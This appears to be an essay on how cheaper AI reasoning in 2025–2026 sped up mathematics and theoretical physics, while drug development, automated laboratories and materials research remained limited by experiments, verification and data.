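In 2025 and 2026, machine reasoning became much cheaper and better, while laboratories, telescopes and hospitals worked at about the same speed as before. This was close to the experiment Jones suggests, though nobody planned it. Research should have sped up soon afterwards in fields limited by thinking power. In other fields, the extra thinking should mostly have added to a backlog of untested ideas.

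The experiment is only partial, because nobody assigned AI to fields at random and AI companies like to try their models on problems with checkable answers. Two years is also too short to see results in fields where a single test can take longer.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has sped up more than any other field. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. It shows that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In October OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts, including its first results on matrix multiplication. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which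 are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. The Navier–Stokes question and the Riemann hypothesis were both on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of seven problems worth a million dollars each.

These results took very different amounts of computing.

| Result | What it took |
|---|---|
| Ten results that OpenAI released before September | About $2,000 of computing for all ten |
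| The October manuscripts | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, on average |
| A disproof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours, plus 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | One mathematician working with Claude for about six weeks |

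The $2,000 is OpenAI's own estimate, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, and covers finding the solutions but not writing them up. The figures for Euler and Navier–Stokes come from International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they put in about a hundred years of agent time. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* puts the reported cost in the millions of dollars, more than the prize. At that scale, thinking power is limited by computing power, and few university departments could have paid for the attempt.

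Most of the October results were far cheaper, and nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 families of related results, about one for every eleven problems. The success rate may have been higher, since OpenAI published only the results it thought significant. The three-hour average presumably leaves out failed attempts. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested publicly available models on 82 unresolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 14 per cent.

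The degree–diameter problem is a more modest example, but its records are tracked publicly. It asks how many points a network can have if each point has at most a certain number of links (the degree) and any two points are at most a certain number of steps apart (the diameter). With three links and two steps the answer is 10, because each point has three neighbours and each neighbour leads to two more points, so 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. For most larger cases nobody knows the answer, and mathematicians keep a table of the largest networks found for 126 combinations of degree and diameter. A computer can check a proposed network exactly by counting steps. According to DeBardeleben, the table's log lists 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, in 80 of the 126 cells. The log is incomplete for earlier years, so we can't tell from it whether AI caused the surge, though the timing is consistent with that.

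We also don't know how long the famous problems would have stayed unsolved without AI. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mathematicians are still working through the draft. If it is correct, AI didn't bring that discovery forward by much.

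### Checking and understanding the proofs

Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Members of the Lean community certified it within a day, using several independent checking programs. But Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude did more and more of the mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

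Maynard's reaction makes sense because almost all mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and wanted more than confirmation. They valued the problem partly because, as Terence Tao said in March, they expected a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant subjects. Alpöge's proof may contain such ideas, but it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet. Researchers are now trying to turn the code into shorter explanations that specialists can follow.

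The October manuscripts created a different backlog, of results waiting for mathematicians to assess them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after publishing them, because of a sign error in one proof, and revised fourteen more. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version at that point. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the result is new or important. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), OpenAI's outside advisers, a group of mathematicians, said that publication only began the process and that people would need time to fit the work into what they already knew.

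The bottleneck in mathematics may have moved from finding proofs to understanding them. Understanding is also a kind of thinking, and machines may soon explain their own proofs well enough that the remaining limit is how fast mathematicians can read.

### Theoretical physics

Agents can now do most of the well-defined calculations that theoretical physicists used to do themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems from specialists who had worked out the answers but not published them. Each answer had to be easy to check and hard to guess. Many contributors took a problem from one of their own papers and changed the setting. For example, one paper dealt with black holes in a five-dimensional universe, and the new problem moved them to four dimensions. A physicist who had helped write the original paper needed about a day to redo the calculation. Two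 of the weaker AI models reused the five-dimensional formulas.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, for less than $3 each on average. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of its answers wrong, but the specialists then found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra still solved 46 without web access, so it had apparently memorised much of the literature. That removes part of the burden of knowledge, since no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. Each agent took the test only once, so small differences in the scores mean little.

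The problems were the kind a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Before such a calculation can begin, someone has to choose a question worth asking and turn it into something that can be calculated. If the calculation proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is nearly as interesting. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are bad at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems they focus on details that people find dull. The researchers could not measure this, and they accept that other physicists may have had better results. But their account resembles what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem of science.

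Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, found the same division of labour. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now keeps agents running almost around the clock. Each day he also has Astra check one of his old papers, and it nearly always finds something to correct. Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist, uses AI to search the literature and do some of his calculations, and says more and more physicists find it useful for calculations that used to be too long. Another physicist reported that Claude took ten hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of working.

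All this has produced many papers, but by mid-October agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, according to Chandra and colleagues. At the end of October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons without quarks, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is a major result, but physicists had trusted the theory for decades and had already used the version with quarks to calculate the mass of the proton. The proof therefore gives an existing theory a firmer mathematical basis and doesn't explain any new observation.

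Kagan-Kans writes that the biggest questions in physics are so open that nobody knows how soon AI can help with them. Calculation used to take much of the time in writing a theoretical paper. Now that it is fast, the slow parts are finding a good question and, for theories of new particles, getting data that could test the answer.

### Searching databases and designing drugs

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes resembling CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more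 likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them.

We therefore can't tell how much of the thinking the machine did, but the search was possible only because biologists had already sequenced the DNA. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding out will take laboratory work, as it did with CRISPR.

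Drug design has a longer record. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, cite Insilico Medicine, which used AI to find a drug candidate for lung fibrosis in 18 months. This step usually takes at least five or six years. The company then needed nearly four more years for animal tests and small human trials. In the last of those trials, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by about 20 in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, so a large trial would have to confirm it.

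Zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, is probably the furthest advanced of these drugs, having succeeded in two phase III trials by the end of 2025. Its designers used machine learning and detailed physical simulations of how molecules bind to their target, so its success is evidence for simulation as much as for AI.

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered drugs had passed clinical trials. Of the 24 that had finished phase I, 21 had passed (88 per cent), compared with 54 per cent in the Eli Lilly estimates. Of the ten that had finished phase II, four had passed (40 per cent), hardly better than Lilly's 34 per cent. With so few drugs, these results could be luck. But they are what we would expect if AI helps chemists make safe molecules that the body absorbs well and doesn't yet help much in choosing which biological process to target. A wrong choice of process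 usually shows up in phase II.

Work on all of these drugs began years before the cheap reasoning of 2026, so they show what older learned models could do. More candidates may even slow trials down. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if AI produces treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

### Automated laboratories

Robots could in principle relieve the shortage of laboratory labor, and some results look impressive. Hebenstreit and colleagues review one case in which an automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist would have needed nearly a year at half a day per experiment. In another case, robots prepared 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, which is only 1.7 times faster.

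The larger figures usually come from running many samples in parallel overnight, while each reaction takes as long as before. Hebenstreit and colleagues add that comparing robots with one person doing one experiment at a time overstates the robots' advantage. The comparison also leaves out setup time, which may not be worth spending on a small project.

The biomedical data scientist James Zou, who has built virtual laboratories staffed by AI agents, says that robots can so far handle only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry. He told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that work with animals is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can be extremely expensive.

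### A ceiling for biomedical research

Hebenstreit and colleagues also tried to estimate how far AI could speed up a whole biomedical project. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. These fell into two groups, one below threefold and the other much higher, and the researchers based a scenario on each. In the near-term scenario, AI makes both thinking and laboratory work twice as fast. In the long-term scenario, thinking becomes 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster.

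They then applied a version of Amdahl's law to an imaginary three-year project, about the length of a doctorate. The project has 24 months of reading, planning, analysis and writing, 9 months of laboratory work that could go faster, and 3 months of waiting for cells or animals that nothing can shorten. These are their results in months.

| | Laboratory work at today's speed | 2 times faster | 25 times faster |
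|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking at today's speed | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| 2 times faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Making thinking 100 times faster cuts the project to about a third of its length. Speeding up the laboratory work as well makes the whole project ten times faster, and the three months of waiting then account for more than 80 per cent of its length.

These ceilings assume that scientists keep doing the same kinds of experiment. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out changes such as replacing an experiment with a simulation, so a blood test that replaced measuring a mouse's lifespan would allow speed-ups above the ceiling. The speed-ups come from the best cases in the literature, often one task in one laboratory.

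Eight senior biomedical researchers rated the long-term scenario against projects they had led. Seven thought it overestimated how much AI could speed up experiments, and seven thought the same about coming up with hypotheses. All seven who rated experimental design thought its figure was too high. The researchers found big gains more believable for ethics paperwork and writing papers. All eight considered the time the scientific community needs to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit. The sample is tiny, and they answered in 2025, before today's most capable agents existed.

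Their records of past projects are probably more useful than their predictions. Those projects took 72 months on average, of which 52 went on tasks that Hebenstreit and colleagues class as cognitive. If all of those tasks were instantaneous, the projects would take 20 months, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. But the cognitive tasks include getting a paper published, which is mostly waiting. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend only about six hours on each round. Faster reasoning could shorten those six hours, but journals would have to change how they work to shorten the rest of the wait.

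### Materials

In 2023 a Google DeepMind team reported that its program GNoME had predicted about 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which some 380,000 should be stable. A learned model proposed the crystals, and density functional theory calculations checked them. Other groups had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. Around the same time the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make 58 predicted compounds and reported making 41 of them in 17 days.

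Chemists soon disputed how much of this was new. In 2024 Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reanalyzed the A-Lab's measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. They judged that about two thirds of the successes were known compounds in which atoms of two elements share the same positions at random. The predictions had given every atom a fixed place, so a known disordered compound looked like a new, ordered one. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed part of GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were both new and useful. Many were small variations on known crystals, and some contained rare radioactive elements.

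Something similar happened in 2025 with MatterGen, a Microsoft program that designs crystals with requested properties. Its developers made one of the crystals it designed and measured its stiffness at within about 20 per cent of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the compound matched one first described in 1972, and that it was in the program's training data.

Proposing candidates therefore now takes almost no effort, but making them and identifying what was made are still slow. The A-Lab's robots mixed and heated powders quickly enough. The lab's problems came mostly from the automated interpretation of X-ray patterns, which better machine reasoning might improve.

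Evidence that AI makes materials researchers more productive is also thin. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials with the help of AI. In May 2025 MIT, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data.

### What scientists report

The survey in which researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses was part of *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study of many fields by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The study also drew on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models such as AlphaFold. It found that scientists use chatbots for help with coding, general analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions and data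 in a particular field.

The scientists surveyed estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and most said they put the time back into research. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as experiments or data collection. Hall notes that the researchers came from online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. According to Gamble, nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to almost a third in the physical sciences and engineering, so most people in those fields still named something else.

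Among scientists who save time by using AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking what it produced. The share is highest in health and the life sciences, where checking a prediction often means running an experiment. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five hours.

Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that it didn't examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If that is typical, a longer queue of hypotheses may hold many more obvious ideas but few more of the surprising ones that discovery depends on.

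Scientists also use ChatGPT more for reading and writing than for coming up with ideas. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures for June and July 2026, when reading and learning made up more than 35 per cent of scientists' research requests to ChatGPT, writing and communication more than 30 per cent, and coming up with ideas and hypotheses about 7 per cent. Outside mathematics, then, the evidence from the last two years mostly concerns what happens when reading, writing and programming get easier.

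### Does mathematics tell us about other fields?

Optimists about thinking power can argue from this record that it was the bottleneck wherever results are easy to check, and that other fields will follow as checking gets easier. Sceptics can argue that mathematics never needed anything except thinking, so its speed-up is not evidence about fields that also need laboratories.

The sceptics are right about mathematics. Its only important input is thinking power, so thinking power is bound to be its bottleneck. The proofs of 2026 are very strong evidence that machines can supply real thinking power, but weak evidence that a shortage of it limits biology.

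Theoretical physics is harder for the sceptics to explain. Much of it needs no new measurements either, at least for years at a time, yet it has produced a great many papers and calculations without a matching number of breakthroughs. One likely reason is that mathematicians had already written down thousands of precise open problems, so OpenAI could give 4,000 of them to a model. The great questions in physics are rarely stated that precisely. If so, being able to check answers easily isn't enough, and somebody also has to state the problem precisely.

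Materials research is a difficult case for the optimists. Checking seemed quick there, because a density functional theory (DFT) calculation can predict in hours whether a crystal should be stable. But a quick check speeds up discovery only if it tests for what people want to discover, and the calculation doesn't show what chemists want to know, which is whether they can make the crystal, whether it is new and whether it is useful.

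Existing data matter too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs tend to come in fields with good data infrastructure, such as structural biology and materials science. AlphaFold and the search for CRISPR-like enzymes fit that pattern. In such fields, earlier researchers have already done much of the physical work of collecting data, so extra reasoning can use the results without waiting for new experiments.

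Slow fields such as drug development haven't had time to show much effect from AI. On the timetable in the Eli Lilly estimates, a drug that an AI agent proposed in January 2026 would reach patients in about 2039. Even if AI made the search for the molecule instant, the drug wouldn't finish phase II until about 2031. If better reasoning about disease is helping, the phase II pass rate should start to rise in the early 2030s.
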